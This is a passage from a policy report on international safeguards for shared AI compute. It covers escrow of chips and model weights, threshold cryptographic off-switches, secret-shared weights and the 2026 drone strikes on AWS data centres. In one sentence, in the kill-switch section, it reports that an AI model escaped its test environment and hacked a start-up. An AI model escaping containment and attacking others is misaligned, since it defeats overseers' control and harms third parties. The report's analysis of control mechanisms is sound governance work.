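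The Afghan Fund's trustees are a US Treasury official, a Swiss diplomat and two Afghan economists. SIGAR (2024), the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, found that the State Department had selected both Afghans and that disbursements required a unanimous vote, which gave the American trustee a veto. The United States would not support returning money to the Afghan central bank until the bank showed, among other things, that it was free of political influence, but senior Taliban figures held its top three posts. SIGAR suggested that Congress ask for more specific criteria. The fund had made no payments for the benefit of Afghans by September 2023, and its board approved a disbursement policy only in June 2026, according to the Afghan Fund (2026). Its assets had meanwhile grown to $4.11 billion.

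This may be a defensible way to keep money from a government that Washington does not recognise, and it has preserved the reserves. But it gives the Taliban little reason to change course, because they seem unlikely to get the money back without giving up control of the central bank. In the condition above, w is close to 1. If Washington chose the trustees and the release tests for Chinese chips or shares, Beijing would have good reason to treat the deposit as already lost.

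### Who owns the uranium in Kazakhstan

A store of nuclear fuel is a useful precedent for a physical asset. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns and controls 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the kind power stations use, at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. Kazakh authorities are responsible for its safety and security. Donors including the United States, the European Union, Kuwait and Kazakhstan contributed $150 million, according to NucNet.

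A country can draw on the store only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted the fuel supply to a nuclear power station and it cannot obtain fuel elsewhere. It must also be complying with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens its nuclear material to inspection. The IAEA explains that its board approved these criteria in advance and its director general decides whether a request meets them. The board does not have to vote on each request, so a hostile member cannot delay one at the board.

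The ownership rule addresses the problem of 1939. The donors gave the agency money to buy uranium that it would own, so none of them can recall the uranium, even under duress. Kazakhstan could still seize the uranium, but it would be stealing from an international agency and would already have fuel-making facilities of its own.

Delivery is a weaker point, because Kazakhstan is landlocked. In June 2015 the agency signed an agreement with Russia allowing shipments to cross Russian territory, according to NS Energy. A custodian may control an asset completely and still need a neighbour's permission to deliver it. The store is also untested. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reported that no one had asked for fuel since it began operating in December 2019.

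A similar reserve of computing power could help members wrongfully expelled from a consortium. Members would pay for chips owned by an international body, and a member that the host had cut off could use them until a panel decided its case. The trigger would be easy to check, since the member either has access to the shared project or does not. But a reserve big enough to matter for frontier AI would cost far more than $150 million, and its chips would not stay useful for nearly as long.

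### Chips that age and weights that copy

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider escrow as a way for the United States to show that it would not use a lead in AI to threaten other countries' survival. They call the idea speculative, identify three difficulties with it, and think the US government is very unlikely to accept it today.

The first question is when to return the deposit. If the custodian returns it on a fixed date, the United States could wait and attack the next day. Patell and Guest suggest depositing chips instead of money. The United States would house many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and go on using them remotely, so it would never need them back. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. Alternatively, the custodian could return the deposit well after AI reached some agreed milestone, which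 would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

The size of the deposit is also hard to set. A sum that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that advanced AI has made far richer. Patell and Guest speculate about depositing things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, or increasing the deposit as the economy grows.

Finally, a country with overwhelming power might take its deposit back by force. To guard against this, the custodian could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack on someone else, so the attacker would have to strike both targets at once.

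Destroying the chips is a much better penalty than seizing them, because a custodian that cannot keep the chips gains nothing from a false accusation. Williamson made the same argument about hostages.

The deposit would also lose value quickly. Suppose the chips in the earlier example start out worth 120 and lose half their value every two years as better ones come out. With f at 0.9 and w at 0.05, the deposit must be worth at least about 71 to restrain its owner, and it would fall below that in roughly 18 months. The depositor would have to keep adding chips, so an AI escrow would depend heavily on replenishment, the obligation that Iran stopped honouring in 1992.

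Repairs create another opportunity for tampering. AI chips often fail, and Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, note that replacing parts could compromise a verified machine unless the other side's inspector is watching. They suggest a shared facility where both sides would examine hardware together, because either could tamper with it while testing it alone. A chip custodian would probably need a similar facility and inspectors who stayed on site.

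Weights do not age in the same way, but newer models soon overtake them. An owner that deposits a copy also keeps the original, so it would lose nothing if the custodian confiscated the copy. The deposit works as a hostage only if the custodian threatens to give the copy to a rival. That would be a serious loss for a country with a lead, but the rival would gain so much that it would have a strong motive to provoke or invent a breach. A mistaken transfer would also be irreversible.

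Remote access is therefore a safer first penalty. The custodian could let the injured side use the model for, say, 30 days while a panel considers whether to transfer the weights. The custodian would need enough chips to run the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) makes the same point about open models, whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese developer Moonshot recommends running its Kimi K3 model on linked groups of at least 64 AI chips, so a government that holds only the weights does not yet have a usable fallback.

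Encrypting the deposited copy could make it less tempting to steal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes encrypting weights so that only chips holding particular secret keys can decrypt and run them. The custodian could keep those chips under guard. However, someone with physical access to a chip might extract its keys unless the makers had substantially hardened it. The weights could also be divided among several holders.

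The custodian would also need to check that it had received the right file. It could put the same confidential test questions to the deposited copy and the model the owner is using, then compare the answers. This might catch an outdated or deliberately weakened copy, but it would not reveal a better model that the owner had kept secret.

Other proposals supply parts of such a system. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides have verified, but it is meant to check whether states follow AI rules. A data embassy is a site abroad that the host promises to treat somewhat like a diplomatic mission. Estonia agreed on one with Luxembourg in 2017 to hold backups of important government data. A draft law that Saudi Arabia published in April 2025 would apply the idea to AI data centres.

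A data embassy protects a guest state from its host but gives a rival no rights over what is inside. Its protection also depends on the host's restraint, which can fail, as the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran showed. None of these proposals is a worked-out escrow agreement between rival states. Patell and Guest come closest, but they do not say who the custodian would be, who would judge a breach or how long a decision could take.

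### What a workable custodian would need

A custodian needs immunity from lawsuits, seizure and sanctions, both in its host country and in the countries that use it. The 1981 agreement with the Dutch settlement bank allowed suits against the bank only in Amsterdam, which would have made a ruling like the Moscow court's harder to use against it. To guard against duress, the custodian should also have to freeze an asset if foreign troops or an emergency decree take control of a depositor, and release it only when both the other party and a neutral judge agree.

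Spreading the assets over several countries would limit what any one host could take. This is easy with money and gold but expensive with chips, which are most useful for training when they are closely connected. Spreading model weights can be dangerous because every extra copy gives thieves another target.

The release rules should work without a fresh political decision. They should specify events that outsiders can observe, such as a missile strike on a listed data centre or the loss of a partner's access for 72 hours, and what happens if the judge does not answer in time. Harack and colleagues mention a rule of this kind for sealed containers of AI chips: a container that lost contact for a set number of seconds would automatically have to be returned for inspection. "Seeking a decisive advantage" would be a bad trigger, because the two sides would not agree on whether it had happened.

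Finally, the custodian should not depend on either side's currency or chips. It could hold gold and several currencies, as the Algiers escrow held gold alongside dollars. Chips are much harder to diversify, given Washington's November rule on remote access, and Chinese chips would give Beijing similar influence over repairs and replacements. The custodian could ask for permanent American licences before accepting deposits, but Congress or a president could revoke them. Rival governments could therefore set up an escrow of gold and mixed currencies fairly soon, but an escrow of frontier chips would need continuing permission from one of the parties it was meant to restrain.

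## Shared off-switches and divided model weights

A custodian can hold chips in escrow only while the country that houses them leaves them alone. With a shared off-switch, the chips could stay in that country but would stop working unless enough partners kept giving permission, so a host that seized them would have little it could use.

Refineries and chemical plants routinely use emergency shutdown systems, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji explain in *AI Kill Switches* (2026). Much of the political argument in 2026 has been about a switch that would let one government shut down AI in its own territory. In July, two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked a start-up, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*,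 reports that in September the British government rejected calls for a switch. A shared switch would belong to several governments, most of them foreign to the country where the chips are.

### How many refusals stop the chips

Bostrom suggests a shared switch as one way to protect foreign investors in an American AGI company. It would work like this.

1. Each of M countries receives its own cryptographic key.
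2. At regular intervals, each country uses its key to send the data centres a signed message. Nobody can forge the signature without the key.
3. The data centres count the messages and keep running as long as at least N have arrived.
4. If fewer than N arrive, the data centres stop.

The chips run only while at least N of the M countries approve, so M − N + 1 countries can halt the project by staying silent. If the US government tried to nationalise the company or cheat its investors, the other countries could halt the data centres until they were satisfied that the US was respecting their contracts.

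MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" has nine founders, so nine is a convenient number for an example.

| Messages needed (N) | Refusals that stop the chips | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | The host can keep the chips running alone |
| 4 | 6 | The host and three friends can shield a breach |
| 5 | 5 | A bare majority can force either outcome |
| 7 | 3 | Any three members can extort the rest |
| 9 | 1 | Any one member can extort the rest |

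N = 4 matches Bostrom's illustration, in which no country can stop the data centres alone but any two-thirds of the countries can. A host that has just seized the project will keep sending its own message, so six of the other eight members have to refuse to send theirs, which raises the threshold among those members to three-quarters.

With N = 7, any three of the other eight members can stop everything. Each of the 56 possible groups of three could demand lower tariffs or a larger share of the computing time in return for sending its messages. Some advocates of collective switches would still set the threshold for a shutdown near this level, at around 30% of members, so that no group of states could protect a dangerous project by colluding or by declining to act.

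No choice of N removes both dangers, because the number of members needed to stop the chips plus the number needed to keep them running always equals M + 1. In MacAskill's plan, the other founders are close American allies that would be slow to defy Washington, so requiring three or four refusals to stop the chips seems more useful than requiring six.

The plan, as published by Forethought, gives the leaders of all the founding members access to the switches but does not specify how many must act together to use them. It could mean that any founder may act alone (N = 9), that all nine must act together (N = 1), or something in between. The draft treaty does not mention the switches.

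A threshold doesn't work with only two rivals. If Washington and Beijing were the only members, N = 1 would let the host keep its chips running with its own message, and N = 2 would let either government stop them at any time. Adding a third member makes a compromise possible. With N = 2, the United States and China would each need the third member's support to stop the other's chips. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how tamper-resistant chips could support treaties, warns that two of three members could combine to make demands of the third.

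The same study suggests separating two decisions that a simple switch combines. Changing the rules that the chips enforce would require every major member's signature, so that no group could rewrite them against one country. Continuing under the existing rules would require only a majority, or even a single signature, so a member that blocked a new rule could not also shut everything down. Requiring only one signature is risky because a government could publicly agree to a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes that harder, but it lets a large enough group withhold the extension to demand concessions from everyone else.

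### Building the permission into the chip

The off-switch has to be somewhere the host cannot easily reach and disconnect it. Cutting the electricity from outside is a poor substitute. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that even US authorities could not lawfully cut an AI system's power quickly, and that on-site backup kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. A foreign government would have even less chance of shutting down a system this way.

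Sending the chips an order to stop would not work either, because their owner controls what information reaches them and could block the order. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a companion to the treaty study, concludes that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires unless a government renews it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such a licence to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. When that amount runs out, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity.

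Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) gives the most detailed design. Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, each controlling a simple operation that the chip needs to work. A circuit generates a random number and sends it out, usually through the chip's owner. The authorities sign a licence that is valid only for that number, and the circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and when none is left, the circuit blocks the operation. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100.

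Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the signing keys. A chip-level licence could then implement Bostrom's count, because the chip would just check for a signature that exists only if enough governments have agreed.

None of these mechanisms is ready to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. Hardware off-switches are on the third step, for technically plausible ideas with no working prototype. Control of training runs by several parties is on the last step. It has no prototype either, and Ansari lists unanswered questions about who would hold the keys and how to choose the signatories. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years for the new chips to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, the chips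 would be widespread some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. AI may speed up the design work, but factories would still have to make the chips and data centres would have to replace their old ones.

A weaker version could come sooner. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed an operating licence for AI chips in 2024. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the center thinks versions of the technology already exist but would need hardening against sophisticated opponents. Petrie has also proposed a switch in firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip, using security hardware that chips already contain. That might be enough for allies who mainly fear theft or smuggling, but it would not satisfy a rival worried about what the host government could do with years of physical access.

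Everyone would also have to trust that the lock has no backdoor. That is harder when one partner's companies design the chips. Ansari regards hidden changes during design or manufacture as the most serious threat from states. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests publishing the security processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. It also suggests buying processors from three manufacturers and acting only when two of the processors agree. Chinese engineers could take part in both the design and the scans, although chip companies may resist showing so much to a competitor.

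### Dividing the weights among the founders

An off-switch controls the chips, but a host that has seized a data centre may care more about the model. In the plan on Forethought's site, each founder holds part of the encrypted model weights, and the project can decrypt them only if two-thirds of the founders agree, which would be six out of nine. The United States has 52% of the votes in the plan, but it would count as just one of the nine founders in a decision to decrypt the weights.

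MacAskill mentions secret sharing, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two people can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

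To require six people, the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree five, a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which five points reveal nothing about the secret. Because the model weights make up an enormous file, the usual approach is to encrypt the file once and divide the short key that unlocks it, rather than divide the weights themselves.

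With nine shares and a threshold of six, the founders could lose three shares in a fire or a war and still recover the model, and any four founders could keep it locked by withholding their shares. This protects stored weights well, such as a backup or a newly trained model the founders have not yet agreed to use. A host that raided the vault would have only its own share and an unreadable file.

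The six-founder rule decides when the model may first run, but it gives the founders little control over what happens afterwards. Chips cannot calculate with weights that remain encrypted in the ordinary way, so the founders have to release the key, which puts a working copy of the weights inside the data centre. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. If the host copies the weights then, the founders' shares no longer protect anything, and the founders cannot undo their agreement to decrypt.

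Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. It keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside a sealed area of the chip. The chip can also send a signed report of which software it is running. The founders could release the key only to chips whose reports showed the approved software, so even the data centre's staff would never see the unencrypted weights.

Cloud companies already sell confidential computing, and Ansari describes the version in Nvidia's H100 as the most relevant to AI governance. But its makers designed it to protect customers from other customers and from the cloud provider's software. Providers generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as outside its scope, and a host government that has taken over the building could attempt one. Ansari thinks a version fit for enforcing agreements still needs research.

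A sealed enclosure around the chips could add protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes two kinds. One shows inspectors that someone has opened it, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. The other detects an intrusion and wipes the chip's secrets or permanently disables it. Four commercial devices, from IBM and Private Machines, have the highest American security rating for such enclosures. Nobody has publicly broken them, although someone did break an older IBM model, and it is unclear how well they would resist an attack by a state. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to release up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip.

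Physical tampering is slow, skilled work, and Ansari thinks it implausible that even a state could do it to thousands of chips one at a time. This difficulty helps protect an off-switch, because a host needs thousands of working chips to train a frontier model. It protects the weights much less, because a host that extracted the whole model from a single group of machines could copy the file as often as it liked. Shared control of chips therefore seems more likely to survive a determined host than shared control of weights.

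### When the messages stop arriving

A chip cannot distinguish a cut cable from a refusal, since in both cases a message fails to arrive. The designer therefore has to choose what the chips do by default when a signatory does not respond, which Ansari lists as another open question.

If the chips stop whenever members' messages fail to arrive, an accident could halt the whole project. Suppose nine members send messages every day, and each independently has a 1% chance of missing a day. If the chips need all nine messages, they will stop about once every 12 days. If they need seven, they will stop only when at least three members fail on the same day, which would happen about once in 34 years. A crisis would make accidents much more common, because one storm, war or cyberattack could stop several members from sending messages at once. The host might then mistake the shutdown for the start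 of an attack by its partners. If it expected such a shutdown, it would also have a reason to begin removing the locks early.

If the chips keep running when the messages stop, a broken cable does no harm. But the host could cut the connection itself and blame a ship's anchor. Its partners would then be unable to switch off the chips when they most needed to. They would also have to guess whether the host was trying to escape shared control, and some might bomb the site because they guessed wrong.

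Stopping by default seems better, as long as the stop comes slowly. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore communication by satellite or carry the licences in on a storage device. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that licensing can work at sites with no internet connection. Each member could also keep a diplomat near the data centre with the right to deliver messages by hand. The host would have trouble explaining why its guards had turned the diplomat away, whereas it could blame a missing signal on bad luck.

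A government that intends to refuse should also say so publicly in a signed statement, so that everyone can tell a political dispute from a broken cable. The chips cannot rely on these statements, because the host could stop the statements from reaching them.

How long a licence should last depends on how quickly AI is advancing. If research ran at ten times its normal pace, a host with seven days left on its licences could make 70 days of ordinary progress before the chips stopped. The treaty study gives three months as an example of how long one set of rules might last before the chips need an update, which would be far too long at that pace. Short licences give the host less time to exploit a breach, but they leave less time to repair a cable. Members may have to shorten the licences as AI speeds up, which means sending more messages, any of which could go missing.

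Early renewal eases this problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) discusses it for governments that voluntarily bind their own chips to a rule. They would promise to renew the rule some time before it expired, so a missed renewal would warn everyone else. Licences could work the same way. If they lasted 14 days and members renewed them every seven, members would have a week after a missed renewal to find out what had happened while the chips were still running.

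The chips could also slow down before they stop. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes hardware that usually runs at full speed and can be slowed by degrees, although the paper is mainly about AI systems that misbehave. The chips could also have a permanent minimum level of service, such as letting small groups of chips run anything and large groups run only models that the members have already approved. Hospitals and banks could then keep using a finished model during a dispute about the next one. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the minimum after the chips had left the factory, so the first versions of the technology would probably leave it out.

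Shutting down in stages could also ease the trade-off between blackmail and shielding. In a group of nine members, three refusals might stop new training runs but leave finished models working, while stopping everything would take six. Three members could then block an attempt to gain a decisive lead, but they could not threaten to shut off the AI that the host's hospitals rely on. This depends on chips being able to distinguish training from use, which Ansari warns may become harder.

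In Petrie's design, a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip is switched off, so it would need a new licence after a power cut. Licences signed beforehand would not work, because each one has to match a number that the chip produces on restarting. An attacker that hit both the power supply and the communication lines could therefore keep a data centre out of use well after the electricity came back. Backup generators would help, as would on-site representatives who could send the new numbers to their governments by satellite, but the governments would still have to answer quickly.

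### Would idle chips deter a seizure?

A shared off-switch reduces what a host would gain by seizing shared chips. A host that cancels a partner's ordinary ownership share captures nearly all of the share's value, but chips that stop working after a seizure are worth much less to it.

The longer a lock keeps seized chips idle, the less the host gains by taking them. Suppose that seizure would cost the host 50 in lost investment and retaliation, and that the chips are worth 120. The host holds back only if it expects to capture less than about 42% of their value. If the chips lose half their value every two years, a six-month lock still leaves the host with about 84% of it. The lock would have to last about two and a half years to deter the seizure on these grounds alone.

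However, the lost time can matter far more than the chips. If research were moving at ten times its normal pace, a host whose chips sat idle for six months would lose five years' worth of normal progress. A lock that could eventually be removed might therefore deter a host racing for a lead, even if it would hardly deter one that wanted the chips for ordinary business.

A shared switch also gives a frightened partner an alternative to bombing a data centre. Shutting the centre down kills nobody, and the members can restart it the next morning if the alarm was false. This may be the best argument for a shared switch, since much of the danger in deterrence by sabotage comes from having to act on poor evidence.

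The host's other chips are a serious weakness, because the host could copy the weights from the shared site and run them elsewhere. The partners would then control a data centre the host no longer needed. The United States already has more than a million H100s' worth of computing power without any such lock. Shared switches would restrain a host only if they covered most of its frontier compute, or if the shared project were so much larger than anything else that losing it would set the host back by years.

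A host with enough time might also defeat the locks. Petrie mainly aims to stop a well-funded private group from secretly unlocking chips, and treats a government working openly on chips it holds as the harder case. The usual answer is that tampering need not be impossible as long as inspectors can detect it. Ansari compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on nuclear material. Detection should work in peacetime, when inspectors can visit and the members can refuse new licences at the first sign of trouble. Once a host expels the inspectors, only the locks protect the partners.

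*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses a simple model to examine what happens if one side gets free of the shared controls and the other does not. Suppose each government values continued cooperation at 1, winning a race at 1.5 and losing at 0, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe for both. Breaking the agreement is then worthwhile only if a government thinks its chance of winning is above 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to about 56%.

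When the two sides only inspect each other, a cheat has roughly even odds, because its rival can resume its own work as soon as it finds out. Locks improve the cheat's odds, because a government that found a way to free its own chips could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted, and could then refuse to renew the rival's licences. For this reason, according to the study, agreements based on inspection would probably be more stable than those based on locks, except where a few hours or days of cheating could be decisive. A neutral custodian might narrow this gap in stability by holding emergency signing keys. If inspectors confirmed that one side had freed its chips, the custodian could use the keys to license the other side's chips, but it would have to act within days.

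The switch would also give hackers a new target. An outsider with no stake in the project could halt it without missiles by stopping enough governments from sending their messages. With nine members, this would take blocking three if N = 7, or six if N = 4. A thief who wanted to keep stolen chips running would need seven members' keys in the first case and four in the second. Each member should also keep a sealed spare key, because a lost key counts as a permanent refusal.

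Another risk is blackmail, which already worries governments. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) quotes the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen, who wants to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Ansari considers this the main objection to disabling chips remotely, ahead of any technical one, because many states will not accept a device that gives others so much leverage over them. If countries share the switch, no single country can threaten to use it, but a group still can. This is partly intended, since Bostrom wants foreign governments to be able to hold out until the host respects their contracts, but the same arrangement would also let them hold out for something else.

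A panel with reserve keys could limit the abuse. Suppose the chips need N = 7 messages to run, and three members refuse, so only six arrive. If the panel found the refusal unjustified, it could add one message and restart the chips. The members would have to limit the panel to a few reserve keys, because with seven it could keep the data centres running against everyone's wishes. They would also have to trust it not to give in to the host, as they would any custodian.

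MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept foreign switches on data centres it mostly pays for, and notes a milder alternative. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its own if it thought the others were breaking the agreement. No founder could then threaten to disable another's chips, and any founder that protested would bear the loss itself. But a country that destroyed a tenth of the chips would leave the host with the other nine-tenths. It would also need a way to reach its chips if they were in another country.

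## Where shared compute is built and who can strike it

A shared off-switch can leave whoever seizes a data centre with idle chips, but it can't protect the data centre from a missile. Partners who build compute together also have to decide where to put it, because the location determines which government can send in police and which countries' weapons can reach the building.

### Four ways to place the chips

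| Layout | Who can seize it | Who can strike it | What the other partners keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint site | The host, all at once | Anyone with the range, in one raid | No chips, only copies of the weights held elsewhere |
| Sites split between the rivals | Each rival, on its own soil | Each rival can hit the site abroad, and outsiders can hit either | The site on their own soil |
| Sites in third countries | The hosts, or an army that occupies them | The host's enemies as well as the partners' | Sites in countries that honour the agreement |
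| Many small sites | Each host, a small fraction | Anyone, but only a fraction per raid | Most of the chips |

A single site is the easiest to inspect and the best for training. It also makes a partner's stake the strongest restraint against attack, because a partner that bombed the site would have no surviving part of the project to benefit from. But the host could seize everything within hours, and an outsider could destroy everything in one successful raid.

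Splitting the chips between the rivals' territories helps only if each rival has some of its own chips in the other's territory. Suppose the United States and China each contribute chips worth 100 units. If each keeps its chips at home, they have two national projects under a joint name, and either can bomb the other's site without losing any chips of its own. If each puts half of its chips in the other country, an attack on the foreign site destroys 50 units of the attacker's own chips. Neither side gains from seizure if both do it, because each loses 50 units abroad and captures 50 at home. That balance would fail if one site had much newer chips, or if a government brought its own chips home before seizing its rival's.

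MacAskill's plan on Forethought's site divides the chips among allies, with half in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Putting half in the United States makes the project more attractive to Washington, and electricity is generally cheaper there and easier to expand. If the United States took over its half, the other eight founders would each have about 6% of the chips, assuming they had divided the rest evenly. They would have to pool the chips from all eight countries to match the American half.

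The draft treaty would also allow the entire second half to be built in one founding country, such as Canada. Canada would then have a site as large as the American one, but the other seven founders would depend on Canada to share it. China could join only as a non-founder, so under either version it would have no project chips on its soil and would keep nothing if the partnership broke up.

Bostrom's plan would spread AGI Corp's data centres abroad, where host countries could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises to investors.

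Suppose the company's chips are worth 100 and seizing them would cost the US government 50 in lost investment and retaliation. If all the chips are in the United States, the government gains 50 by seizing them. If chips worth 60 are spread equally over three other countries, it can seize only 40, which is less than the cost, so it holds back. Each of the other hosts could seize chips worth 20, but a small country that depends on American trade would probably lose more than that by doing so. However, a government that seizes 40% of the chips may also get a complete copy of the weights.

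Shared compute could be spread further, across many small sites. With 50 sites in 20 countries, most hosts could seize only a few per cent of the total, and an attacker would need 50 successful raids to destroy it all. But each site needs guards, inspectors and usually its own copy of the weights. Cheating would also be harder to detect, because an undeclared fifty-first site would look much like the others.

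### The case for keeping compute easy to destroy

Some advocates of collective deterrence think the partners should deliberately build compute that they can destroy. This would extend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (deterrence by sabotage) to a project that many countries control together.

1. If governments concentrate most frontier chips in a few known places, inspectors can follow the chips from factory to data centre and are more likely to notice a large project anywhere else.
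2. If those places are far from cities, a strike on one of them would kill few people, which makes a threat to strike more believable.
3. A member with suitable weapons could then stop a dangerous project without the consent of the host, the other members or the institution in charge.
4. Since every government knows this, none has much to gain by trying to take the project over.

The institution would restrict an offender's access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing in general. Members could also jointly use off-switches. If all of this failed, or if someone had captured the institution itself, individual states could attack the buildings with missiles as a last resort. The advocates also suggest equipping the largest clusters with devices that could destroy them on command.

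An institution with most of the world's frontier chips would be extremely powerful. Outsiders could still attack it after every lock, court and custodian had failed, which is an advantage because it is hard to think of another check that needs no cooperation from anyone inside.

The argument is less convincing when the site is in a nuclear-armed country. Its advocates point out that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking nuclear retaliation. But Russia could lose an oil refinery or an airfield and carry on with the war. A government that believed its future depended on a single AI site might respond very differently to losing it. Fewer people would die in a strike if the site were in a remote place, but the host's loss would otherwise be just as great.

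The argument also covers only members, who have agreed on when a strike would be justified, and the attacker in 2026 was a country outside any such agreement.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran in late February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, this was the first use of physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure.

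The attacks disrupted banking, payments and other digital services in the UAE and the surrounding region. AWS reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

Much of the damage was permanent. According to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026), AWS announced on 15 September that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain, where its website lists three. It also could not restart one of its three sites in the UAE and was still working on the other two. Most customers had already resumed operations elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy. Customers who had kept data only in Bahrain, or only at the UAE site that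 AWS could not restart, lost it. AWS said it was replacing the infrastructure and would give an update in the coming months.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power supplies, so that a fire or flood in one should not affect the others. But the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what this design could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Zones in the same region have to be fairly close together to exchange data quickly, and in a small country they are all within range of the same drones. A shared project would need a backup in a different part of the world to survive a war.

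RUSI thinks Iran very probably chose the Emirati data centres deliberately, perhaps to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, to disrupt or learn about military computing, or to make ordinary people feel the war. The attackers probably did not know whether the American or Israeli military used these buildings. An American company was also a more attractive target than other foreign companies because American technology shares matter so much to the US stock market.

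International law gave the data centres little practical protection. It allows attacks on military data centres and forbids them on purely civilian ones, but many cloud companies serve both military and civilian customers. Before striking a building that serves both, an attacker must weigh the military benefit against the harm to civilians, but it usually cannot find out who is using the machines. A shared AI project could let inspectors publicly confirm that no armed force uses its site. That would remove one excuse for an attack, though it might not stop an attacker who mainly wanted to frighten investors.

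### The Abu Dhabi campus and its terms

The largest project under threat was the UAE–US AI Campus, which the two countries' presidents unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of capacity. The Emirati company G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies. The terms reserve the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and the two governments promised to strengthen checks on who uses it.

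According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in exchange for Nvidia chips and other American technology. Stargate is a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. American companies will therefore have equipment on a campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE has money in the United States. If the US government mistreated the Emirati investment, the UAE could retaliate against the campus, and if the UAE mistreated the campus, the US could retaliate against the investment.

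Those stakes could not restrain Iran, because Iran had no part in the project. In April its armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt first phase of the campus, as a potential target. It showed a map of the supposed location, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked.

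Fear of retaliation can still deter an outsider, but the United States and Israel were already attacking Iran, so one more raid by Iran probably added little to the retaliation it risked. Having a powerful American partner may even have made a strike more likely.

A third country's stake might deter an attacker that depends on that country. The companies that RUSI names from Iran's published list of "legitimate targets" are all American, although Alibaba and other Chinese companies have a small but growing presence in the Gulf. China is by far the largest buyer of Iranian oil. Iran might therefore have hesitated to bomb a building full of Chinese equipment, though this is speculation because there is no record of Iran considering such a target. The UAE's agreement with the United States also makes such a building much less likely. The example still suggests that partners should identify the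 countries their likely attackers depend on too much to offend, and consider offering them a share.

### Did the attacks fail?

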